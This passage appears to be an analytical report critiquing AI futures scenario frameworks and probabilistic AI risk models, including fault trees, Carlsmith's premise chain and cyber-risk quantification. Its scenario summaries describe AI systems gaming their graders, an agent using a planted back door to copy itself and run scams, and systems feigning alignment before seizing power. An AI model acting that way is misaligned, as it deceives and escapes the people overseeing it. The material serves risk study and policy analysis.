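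| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, by investing over $10 billion, nationalising companies or forming far-reaching partnerships with them |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that bans models above some threshold or leaves them to designated international companies |

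Public backlash would have counted as a yes if more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to shut down AI progress completely. CFG dropped it as a cause because its main effects would be to pressure companies to stop building larger models and to make a safety agreement more likely.

The question on job loss was whether AI would raise American unemployment by at least five percentage points. CFG dropped the question because it saw job loss as a consequence that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the question on automated research partly covers. This decision is harder to defend, because the British scenarios *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have equally capable AI but very different levels of unemployment. A labour ministry using CFG's framework would have to restore the question.

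CFG also left out a sudden takeoff, from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, because its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. This seems a strange reason to drop it from a study of risk. CFG's *The future of AI* does, however, sort the five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, so readers first see the kind of two-axis grid that CFG had used morphological analysis to avoid.

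Yes-or-no answers are easy to combine, but they can put similar cases in opposite categories, such as a lead of eleven months and a lead of thirteen. The questions also have no dates. In one of CFG's stories, countries don't sign a binding agreement until 2031, so a single set of nine answers can't describe the whole pathway.

### From 512 configurations to 210

Nine questions with two answers each give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. CFG named four combinations of answers to exclude:

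- no automated AI research and no scalable alignment;
- no automated AI research and an escalating US–China rivalry;
- a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement;
- powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails.

CFG doesn't report how many configurations these exclusions leave, but the number is easy to work out because the questions fall into separate groups:

- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. With automated research, all four combinations of the other two answers are allowed. Without it, only one is (alignment solved, no rivalry). That leaves 5.
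- Front-runner, US lead and agreement have eight combinations, and one goes. That leaves 7.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, and one goes. That leaves 3.
- No exclusion involves useful agents, so both answers stay. That leaves 2.

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 configurations

CFG's exclusions leave about 41% of the configurations, compared with the 1% to 10% that Ritchey usually sees. Only the exclusion about the front-runner comes close to removing a contradiction. The exclusion about rivalry is a judgement of plausibility, since CFG thinks AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. CFG made the other two exclusions because it considered the combinations less relevant. Without those two, 336 configurations would remain, 126 more than CFG kept.

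CFG argues that misalignment is less dangerous if AI research is not automated, because the systems are less likely to become highly capable. That would be a reason to ignore the alignment question in such futures, but CFG's alignment exclusion instead removes those in which alignment is unsolved. As a result, alignment is solved in all 42 remaining configurations without automated research. This seems to rule out CFG's own scenario of stalled progress, in which systems routinely trick the software that grades them and nobody has found a general remedy.

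The argument is also doubtful. In CFG's *Big AI* scenario, agents speed up AI research by only 50% in the first year, far below the threshold, but companies soon rely on them for much of their work. Misaligned agents in that position could do a lot of damage without automating AI research.

CFG's arms race story also weakens the case for excluding scenarios that have rivalry but no automated research. In the story, the American president starts a secret project with the leading companies in late 2026, after a model finds unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. AI agents don't greatly accelerate research until about a year later. If hacking ability is enough to start the race in the story, it could also start one in a world without automated research.

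### Two slips in the definitions

CFG defines the narrow US lead as less than a year in its list of dimensions, but as at least a year where it explains the exclusion.

The exclusion makes sense given the definition in the list. An American company that is a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones, so the US lead can't be narrow. CFG allows the combination if there is an agreement, perhaps because a multinational consortium could then be in front. The exclusion still mistakenly removes a possible future in which the front-runner is Chinese, because an American developer that trails its Chinese rival is, strictly speaking, "less than 1 year ahead" of it.

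With the other definition, the exclusion removes futures in which one American company is far ahead of everyone and no agreement restrains it. Those futures are logically consistent, and a government worried about concentrated power would want to study them. Both versions remove 30 of the 240 configurations that the other exclusions leave, so the error can't be detected from the total of 210.

The exclusion about open-weight models doesn't match CFG's explanation for it. CFG says it left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model but no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered them less relevant to policy rather than improbable. That would mean excluding open models with adequate guardrails. The combination CFG lists has inadequate guardrails, so it removes the futures CFG wanted to keep. Correcting this would still leave 210 configurations, but 70 of them would be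 different. If both exclusions were read the opposite way, 90 of the 210 would change.

Even the corrected version wouldn't quite match what CFG intended, because its guardrails question covers closed models and biological design tools. Criminals could misuse an open-weight model on a huge scale even if the safeguards on every closed model held.

The mistakes may be only in CFG's description of its method. One published ending is about the misuse of an open-weight model, so the team probably followed its explanation rather than the combination it listed. But an outsider who tried to rebuild the set from the published rules would get the wrong set.

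### From 210 to about ten

The exclusions accounted for only a small part of the selection. CFG reduced the remaining configurations to about ten outlines through internal discussion, by deciding which kinds of world it had to include. One was competition between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Twenty-four of the 210 configurations fit that description. The team wrote a separate scenario only if differences in the other answers, such as those on alignment or open-weight models, would change what the story meant for decision-makers.

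CFG's team chose the scenarios using its own judgement and later revised the choice with outside comments, whereas the British government's office put its final choice to a vote of experts. Nobody else could repeat CFG's choice from the nine questions. That is acceptable for a set of prompts, and CFG says it chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought. It also decided not to give them likelihoods.

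Choosing scenarios by relevance affects which policies do well when people test them against the set. In a progress report on *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a Manifund page for a grant that helped pay for the work, CFG says it tested more than forty policy options against all five scenarios. In April 2026 it published the twenty that did well in every one. An option that does well in all five is robust only across the futures CFG selected. A ban on powerful open-weight models, for example, would look better in a set that leaves out futures where such models exist and do little harm.

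The selection also can't support claims about what is likely, because the team decided which scenarios to include. The Centre for Future Generations lists "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" as a key takeaway. The lack of a non-disruptive future among the five scenarios isn't evidence for that view, though the evidence the Centre gives elsewhere, such as companies that stop hiring for work AI can do, may justify it.

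### Where the endings part

| Scenario | Shared story | Where the endings part | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Agents remain unreliable, good training data runs short and investment dries up | The leading company finishes an enormous last training run in 2027 | *A Bright Winter*: the run disappoints. *Decentralised Mayhem*: it succeeds, and a rival releases an equally good open-weight model |
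| Big AI | Three American companies take about 85% of the market for advanced AI | The EU tries to tighten its data protection rules in late 2027 | *The Agent Economy*: this confrontation doesn't occur, and agents do 40% of America's mental work by 2029. *Silicon Blackmail*: the companies threaten to leave Europe, and the EU backs down |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes, and the US and China later ban the release of more capable models | Alignment research succeeds or falls behind from 2029 | *Licensed Utopia*: researchers solve the main problems, and a treaty follows. *Unstable Pause*: they don't, and the pause starts to give way |
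| Arms Race | Both states run secret projects, and the US rejects a Chinese proposal for a pause | China moves against Taiwan in August 2028 | *Hot War*: it invades. *Multipolar World*: it blockades the island |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development and is running whole organisations by 2030 | No visible event, only a difference in what the systems want | *The Cognitive Revolution*: they mostly serve people. *Loss of Control*: they were waiting to seize power |

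In *The Plateau*, the successful training run leads to harm only after a competitor releases the weights of a similar model four months later. That model's safeguards are meant to survive retraining, but a research group removes them by December 2027, and criminals use the model for mass hacking and ransomware. Governments then ban open publication of models above 10²⁶ operations, but they can't recall the existing copies. People still direct the AI systems in this ending, often for criminal purposes, but governments have lost most of their influence over who has them. The two endings can't show how much of the damage comes from the open release, because only one of them includes the more capable model. CFG would need a third ending in which the run succeeds and the competitor keeps its weights private.

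The two endings of *Big AI* have nearly the same technology, and Europe depends on the three companies in both. In *Silicon Blackmail*, a government tests that dependence and the companies threaten that government. They make the same threat to American states that propose audits of AI used for hiring and lending. *The Agent Economy* could turn into *Silicon Blackmail* as soon as somebody tried to regulate. People keep reasonable control of the AI systems in both endings, but elected governments lose influence over the pathway in *Silicon Blackmail*. CFG also assumes that training runs grow more slowly in that ending because the companies concentrate on selling products, so slower technical progress doesn't protect against corporate power.

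*Diplomacy* is the only scenario in which an accident makes the world safer. An agent called Nova, told to make quick profits, uses a back door it planted earlier to copy itself onto rented servers. It makes about $140,000, mainly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. The incident frightens the public, and governments fund joint safety research. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, although development continues in private.

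*Licensed Utopia* and *Unstable Pause* diverge while the same ban is in force. In *Licensed Utopia*, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model and have a general solution to scheming six months later. A treaty with licences, audits and inspections follows in 2031. In *Unstable Pause*, new systems no longer reason in readable text, and the ban keeps foreign safety institutes from studying the best models. In 2031 the American president allows a limited use of powerful research agents, and China does the same within days. The ban gives researchers time but doesn't guarantee that they succeed. For policy, the most useful difference between the two endings is access to the models, because governments can't order a breakthrough but could let trusted outsiders study the models.

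The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* suggests that meaningful cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents. The *Diplomacy* scenario illustrates this idea but is not evidence for it, because the same people wrote both the accident and the response. A real accident could just as easily lead each government to blame the other.

In *Arms Race*, much depends on whether people have time to think. In *Hot War*, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, with little human oversight, and the fighting spreads to data centres before the United States threatens a nuclear response. The systems follow their operators' plans, but the operators have stopped checking them. The blockade in *Multipolar World* also leads to a nuclear standoff, but a 72-hour ultimatum leaves time for concessions. The two sides then agree to pause some military AI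 programmes, although neither can confirm that the other has complied. The United States had rejected a pause a month earlier because nobody could verify it, but accepted one without better verification once the danger of war was much greater.

*Take-off* is the scenario in which it is hardest to identify a decision that separates the good ending from the bad one. By 2030 people mostly approve what AI systems recommend, so they have already lost much of their control in both endings, and nobody at that point could tell which ending they were heading for. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, people are healthy and rich, although the systems sometimes spend resources on mathematics that people would have used for other things. In *Loss of Control*, the systems have drones kill dozens of leaders in 2032 and then agree on a single successor to pursue a compromise between their different goals.

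The useful decisions come before the two endings split. In 2027 a small team at the leading company suspects that its systems only appear aligned, and the executives dismiss the concern. A competitor asks the government to slow development, and the government ignores it. Both endings include these mistakes, so CFG doesn't show what would have happened if the executives or the government had listened.

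The nine questions don't explain all five splits. As far as the stories show, the two endings of *Big AI* would get the same nine answers, and so would the two endings of *Arms Race*. A threat from three companies or a president's choice between an invasion and a blockade can matter as much as anything in the framework. The endings of *Take-off* may also have the same answers, because the systems could have turned out well without anyone knowing a reliable alignment method.

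### Reviewers, computing power and the cutoff

CFG says 20 experts reviewed the scenarios, although its list has 18 names, three of them its own senior fellows. It invited people from universities, civil society and government and excluded anyone working directly for the AI industry. The experts read a draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November, and some sent comments in early 2025. CFG borrowed parts of the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds. It asked the group to criticize the scenarios and identify gaps, not to estimate probabilities, and it notes that their help doesn't imply endorsement.

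CFG originally assumed that a government-backed arms race would lead to open conflict. Some expert reviewers thought that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long, tense standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

CFG also projected the computing power of the largest training run in each year. Its starting point is an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which it counts as the largest run of 2024. It assumed different yearly growth for each scenario:

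| Scenario | Initial yearly growth | Yearly factor for slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | 2.5 times | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 times | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | 0.9 |

Growth slows because of limits on electricity, chip production, data and the speed of communication between chips. All five starting rates are below the past trend, which the Centre for Future Generations puts at four to five times a year since 2010, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

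The projection for *Take-off* also conflicts with its story. Özcan and colleagues assume there that training compute grows more than fivefold a year, and their leading models have used over 10²⁹ operations by the summer of 2028. Growth of 3.5 times a year, even without any slowing, gives much less:

4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴ = 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028

With fivefold annual growth, the figure would be 2.9 × 10²⁹, which fits the story. Part of the gap between the chart and the story could arise because the story's total includes several later rounds of training. Still, an official who used the chart to plan electricity supply would prepare for a different *Take-off* from the one described in the text.

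The content cutoff for the scenarios was April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong open-weight models, and Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, after the structured sessions, so CFG included both developments without a full external review. It added a more distributed group of developers to *Take-off* in response to the DeepSeek models. CFG says in its July 2026 grant report that it has kept revising the published scenarios.

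### Which thresholds has the world crossed?

The threshold for useful agents is the closest to being met, at least in software. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that the most advanced systems had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. But CFG requires reliable work and human-level results on all relevant tests, and the best models completed the 12-hour tasks in METR's measurements only about half the time.

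The American lead is probably narrow, and there is probably no clear front-runner. The office's evidence is that an open-weight model catches up with a closed one after about three months, and Chinese companies have released some of the strongest open-weight models. If so, no company's released models could be a year ahead. A secret lead is possible, and in several of CFG's stories, companies hide their best systems.

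Automated research is harder to judge from outside, because CFG counts an ability that developers may not be using. CFG's threshold is a threefold speedup of the whole research process, so reports that AI writes a company's code wouldn't be enough to show that it has been met. In *Take-off*, agents double the pace of work on algorithms in 2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times faster because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments.

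Two answers are still no, because nobody has demonstrated a method of scalable alignment and the US, the EU and China have no binding agreement of the kind CFG describes. The amount of money invested is no longer much of a test for the question on rivalry, which is about governments seeking a decisive strategic advantage. The Stargate project for American data centres was to cost about €440 billion, but the companies OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle backed it. Whether governments are seeking such an advantage depends on their intentions, which they have reason to conceal.

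No one can confidently answer yes to the guardrails question. If no attack has killed a million people, that could be because the safeguards worked, the models weren't capable enough, or nobody seriously tried. A 3% change in an election would be difficult to trace to AI.

For open-weight models, the answer depends on training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate. Compute may also be the wrong measure, because DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o with a fraction of the training compute, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so an open-weight model could become dangerous below 10²⁷ operations.

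## Models that assign probabilities to pathways

CFG and the British government left likelihoods out of their scenarios, while Kilian and colleagues combined their likelihoods by averaging, which doesn't give joint probabilities. To calculate joint probabilities correctly, an analyst has to estimate conditional probabilities. Engineers who study nuclear accidents have used such estimates since the 1970s, and several groups have borrowed their methods for AI.

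### How one condition changes the chance of another

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a race between leading developers is 0.6. Government oversight is weak with probability 0.7 if there is a race and 0.2 if there isn't. Then:

race and weak oversight = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

weak oversight, with or without a race = 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

An analyst who knew only the overall figures and treated the two conditions as independent would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

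| World | Correct probability | If treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Race, weak oversight | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Race, adequate oversight | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| No race, weak oversight | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| No race, adequate oversight | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Wrongly assuming independence makes both the worst and best worlds look less likely than they are. It also affects what people learn from evidence. If oversight turns out to be weak, the probability of a race should rise from 0.6 to 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, but under independence it would stay at 0.6.

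These figures don't show whether stopping the race would improve oversight. It would if racing makes governments relax their rules. But if distrust between states causes both the race and the weak rules, an agreement that ended the race without reducing the distrust might leave the rules as weak as before.

A Bayesian network records such assumptions in a diagram with a node for each uncertain question and arrows from each node to those it directly influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of answers to the questions that directly influence it. The example needs one arrow, from race to oversight, and two rows in the oversight table. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the tables can grow exponentially and that the arrows can't form a loop. The ban on loops is a problem here because weak oversight could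 also encourage a race. A modeller can avoid the loop by using separate nodes for each year, so that this year's oversight affects next year's race, but that requires more judgements.

A fault tree starts from the outcome that people want to avoid, called the top event, and works down to its causes. Under an AND gate, every cause must occur. Under an OR gate, one is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q:

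AND = p × q

OR = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If two independent causes each have a probability of 0.5, an AND gate gives 0.25 and an OR gate gives 0.75. If the causes depend on each other, the analyst has to replace q, the second cause's probability, in the AND formula with the probability of the second cause given the first.

In cross-impact methods, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began developing in the 1960s, experts estimate the initial probability of each event and how much its occurrence would raise or lower the probabilities of the others. A computer then simulates many sequences of events, adjusting the probabilities along the way. Experts can easily give inconsistent estimates. For example, if an expert gives a race a probability of 0.6 and weak oversight 0.5, the probability of weak oversight given a race can't exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, so an expert who puts it at 0.9 has to revise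 at least one of the three estimates.

A later version by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, called cross-impact balances, doesn't use probabilities. Experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders each of the others, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst keeps the configurations in which the other conditions support each dimension's condition at least as strongly as any alternative. This can rule out combinations that pass every pairwise check, such as a slow takeoff with one developer and no agreement, because a slow takeoff and the lack of an agreement would both favour more developers. But the method doesn't estimate how likely the remaining configurations are.

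### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies a fault tree to one kind of disaster. Its top event is a major global catastrophe that a superintelligence causes after improving itself. One level down, an AND gate joins two requirements: the superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. These break down into six conditions, all of which must hold:

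- A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start improving itself.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Loss of control is therefore a step towards the top event in their tree. An analyst who considered loss of control a catastrophe could stop after the first three conditions, and the probability of catastrophe would be at least as high.

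OR gates lower in the tree represent alternative routes. A seed AI could have a new design, emulate a whole human brain or be of some other kind. Emulation has its own AND gate, because researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about when containment fails. They first write that it fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then restate this as a system taking off and nobody containing it, which requires both failures. Their definition of containment supports the second reading, since a system that never takes off can't dominate anyone. If each safeguard had an independent 0.5 chance of failing, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 under the first reading and 0.25 under the second.

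Developers could build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that might work. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one would be enough or all four were necessary, so they deliberately left the gate for safe goals undecided and marked it "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 0.5 chance of failing. If any one is enough, all four must fail for the whole effort to fail, which has a probability of 0.06. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is 0.94. The choice of gate alone changes the result fifteenfold.

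Interventions enter as decision nodes, which stand for choices instead of chance events, with arrows to the parts of the tree they could affect. There are five:

- Boards that review the risks of research affect the creation of each type of seed AI, and whether developers use containment at all.
- Enhancing human abilities affects a slow takeoff, because people might keep up with the system for a while.
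- Confinement, which means restrictions built into the system, affects whether a superintelligence escapes.
- Enforcement by other AI systems also affects whether it escapes.
- Encouraging safety research affects attempts to give the system safe goals.

The arrows point to the lowest nodes because an intervention may work better on one route than another. A review board might stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerged from the internet. The five interventions fall under only three of the six conditions: building a seed AI, containment, and human attempts at safe goals. Barrett and Baum call the arrows illustrative, so an analyst could add others, but no policy can change whether a takeoff is physically possible.

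Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. With probabilities, an analyst could calculate the chance of the top event with and without an intervention, and the difference would be the intervention's differential risk. OR gates often make this difference smaller than people expect. If a review board cut the probability of one route to a seed AI from 0.3 to 0.1 but left another independent route at 0.4, the chance of a seed AI would fall only from 0.58 to 0.46.

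The tree covers a narrow set of futures. It leaves out catastrophes that criminals cause with an obedient system and wars between states that use AI, so its probability cannot be the total risk from advanced AI.

### Mapping disagreements before measuring them

The project *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022), by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues, covers more of the debate. It grew out of an earlier diagram by Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI safety. The authors divided their model into connected modules:

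- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence;
- routes to high-level machine intelligence;
- how abilities would grow afterwards, including through self-improvement or sudden jumps;
- whether training could produce a system that pursues an objective of its own;
- what safety research could change;
- ways people could lose control, and other failures.

A disagreement about an early module affects the later ones. For example, a person who thinks that human intelligence appeared suddenly in evolution may find a sudden jump in AI more plausible. Such a jump would leave less time for safety research to correct mistakes and make it easier for one system to get ahead of everyone. Someone who accepts every later step but rejects the analogy with evolution would give a very different probability of catastrophe. The two could see from the map that they should argue about evolution first.

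The team built the model in software that can take probabilities, but the 2022 report offers a structure for the debate and does not use expert judgements to estimate risk. The model helps readers find disagreements but is poor for ranking them, because without numbers nobody can tell whether settling the argument about evolution would change the final probability by thirty percentage points or by one.

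### Carlsmith's chain and the problem of many stages

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a much simpler structure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
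| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

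0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

The chain is a fault tree with a single AND gate. Carlsmith was right to multiply the probabilities, because each is conditional on all the premises before it. But small changes to them can greatly change the result. Raising the last probability to 100% and every other by ten percentage points gives 13%, while lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for one of these premises, yet differences of that size across all of them change the result almost eightfold. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

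Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Among other things, he argues that people hesitate to give probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the product. Six stages at 80% give 26%, and ten give 11%. If the right figure for each stage was 95%, the products should have been 74% and 60%.

He also thinks people fail to condition each estimate properly on the earlier stages. In the race example, someone might answer 0.5 for weak oversight without assuming that a race is already under way. The product would then be 0.30 instead of 0.42, more than a quarter too low after only two stages. In Carlsmith's chain, anyone estimating the fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That world probably has more capable systems and worse safeguards than the one they had in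 mind at the start.

These are errors in estimating the stages, and the multiplication is sound. A single overall guess isn't obviously better, because it leaves the same judgements implicit. One check is to merge two stages and ask for a single probability. If an expert gives 65% and 40% for the separate stages, which multiply to 26%, but gives 50% for the pair, at least one of the answers is wrong. Another check is to estimate the probability that everything needed for humanity to avoid disaster goes right, using a chain of stages again, and see whether the two results add up to 100%.

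The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a system is safe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in an overall safety claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the fault tree.) If ten independent claims must all be true, 99% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.9% confidence in each. People who distrust long chains of claims that lead to catastrophe should be equally wary of long chains in safety arguments.

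### Many routes to the same catastrophe

Kaj Sotala made the opposite objection in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). People who doubt AI risk often attack a single scenario, such as a system that becomes superintelligent overnight and escapes from its laboratory. Refuting that scenario does not rule out the other routes to danger that Sotala described, in which a system could gain power gradually, several systems could gain it together, or people could hand control to AI because it was profitable.

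An OR gate can make this argument look very strong. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all of them require that developers fail to align their systems, which has a probability of 0.2, and that each route then has a 0.5 chance of leading to catastrophe. Each still has an overall chance of 10%, but the total is now:

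0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.19

The total can't exceed 0.2, no matter how many routes someone adds. Adding routes and treating them as independent therefore inflates the estimate, just as adding stages can shrink it.

Carlsmith's chain already allows for some of Sotala's routes, because its premises are broad. Its fifth premise covers both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of power, and many systems could contribute. It leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by misaligned systems, so its 5% estimate isn't the total risk. A good model of AI risk probably needs both AND gates and OR gates, with shared causes such as misalignment as separate nodes that several routes depend on.

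### From scenarios to annual damage

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators published three papers on quantifying scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as combining scenario building, which lays out the steps from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and severe the harm is. According to the paper, most existing work does these separately and tends to overlook dependencies between events.

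The method in the second paper, by Murray and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each one down into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change the quantities.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The first step resembles morphological analysis. For cyber-attacks, the dimensions are the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and the examples in the paper give 560 combinations. The team prioritises combinations that have been common in the past and drops unrealistic ones. This makes the numbers easier to estimate, but the team admits that it favours familiar scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles. The team defends the choice for forecasts of the next 12 months, a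 much shorter period than Carlsmith had to consider.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. The expected damage in a year is the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With invented figures:

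without AI: 100 × 20 × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million

with AI: 120 × 30 × 8% × $250,000 = $72 million

The damage is 3.6 times as high, although none of the four quantities even doubles. A model that included only the chance of success would miss more than half of this increase.

The model calculates the chance of success from a chain of stages. For each stage, experts estimate the probability of success, given that the attacker has completed the previous stage and has AI of a certain ability. The team asked for one figure for each broad tactic, even when an attacker might use it several times, because finer detail would have needed too many estimates. Each simulation run takes all its figures from one expert, to avoid mixing one expert's success rates with another's damage figures.

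A panel of human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates. Each included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. The process takes weeks or months.

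The experts agreed much less about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement over these quantities also grew with the ability of the hypothetical AI. The scale may explain part of this, since a probability can't exceed one but the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement is still a serious problem for the estimate of expected damage, because an error in the number of attackers affects it as much as an equal percentage error in the chance of success.

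Some individual answers were also odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Both benchmarks in the study test technical tasks rather than the ability to deceive people, so experts had to extrapolate for any step that depends on deception.

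For the other scenarios, the team used a language model that played five cybersecurity experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average. It was least reliable for quantities such as the number of attackers, on which the human experts disagreed most. Its estimates of these quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and the total increase in risk could be more than ten times smaller.

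The best AI of October 2025 raised the models' estimate of expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, though the researchers had chosen scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers.

A small test gives some evidence that experts can check the baseline figures, which assume no AI. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases. Loss of control has no record of past disasters and no baseline without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a forerunner of the December papers, concludes that early estimates for such unprecedented risks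 must rely heavily on expert judgement. The December team believes its method would work for loss of control but has tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks.

The method also has gaps that would tend to make it underestimate the risk. Its OR gates leave out routes that nobody thought of, and its simulation may understate rare, enormous losses, which the paper proposes modeling separately. It doesn't measure the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

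### How many judgements a large table would need

The number of probability judgements needed for a full scenario framework depends on how much its dimensions influence each other. If every dimension could affect every other, each configuration would need its own probability, except the last, which follows from the rest because they must sum to 1. CFG's nine yes-or-no questions would then require 2⁹ − 1 = 511 judgements, and the fourteen dimensions of Kilian and colleagues would require more than 15 million.

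A Bayesian network cuts this down by leaving out arrows. Suppose that each of CFG's questions depends directly on at most two earlier ones. The first question then needs one probability, the second needs two and each of the other seven needs four:

1 + 2 + 7 × 4 = 31 judgements

Fourteen dimensions with three conditions each would need 224 probabilities under the same rule, compared with almost 4.8 million without it. Each expert would face more than four times as many questions as in the ransomware study, and the questions would be harder. For example, an expert might have to estimate how likely strong international governance is in a world with monopolisation and a moderate competitive takeoff. The rule also assumes that each dimension depends on at most two others, which would be wrong for any dimension that depends on three.

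Most modellers save effort by assuming that the quantities in their models are independent. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, say this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others. The number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten quantities. They consider the effort of modelling these relations a strong practical argument for using fewer quantities.

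In the small example with takeoff, access and a binding agreement, ten of the twelve configurations passed the consistency assessment, so nine judgements are enough to give all ten a probability: one for takeoff, four for access given takeoff, and four for an agreement given both. Another ten would give the chance of catastrophe in each configuration. With these 19 judgements, a committee could calculate the total risk, the differential risk of an agreement in each world where one is possible, and how much either would change if one of the judgements was wrong.

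A small model's results still depend on which dimensions its builders leave out. If it has no dimension for alignment, each expert has to make an unstated assumption about how likely alignment is to succeed, and two experts who give the same answer may be assuming different things. Adding the dimension would reveal these differences, but even with only two possible values, it could double the number of catastrophe estimates. The extra estimates are probably worthwhile for alignment, which affects nearly every pathway, but not for the region where advanced AI first appears.

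Workshop participants doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile with such poor data. They favoured using several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but rank three policies in the same order, and that ranking could be enough for a government to act on. The agreement would mean little if both models relied on the same doubtful estimate, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to test either model against.

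## Degrees and causes of losing control of AI

Scenario builders usually distinguish only two or three conditions of control. CFG, for example, classifies scenarios by a yes or no answer to whether developers know a reliable method of alignment. A "no" could describe a world where AI agents sometimes delete a company's files or one where nobody can stop them. It also doesn't show how people lost control, which a government would need to know to prevent it.

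### Three degrees of loss

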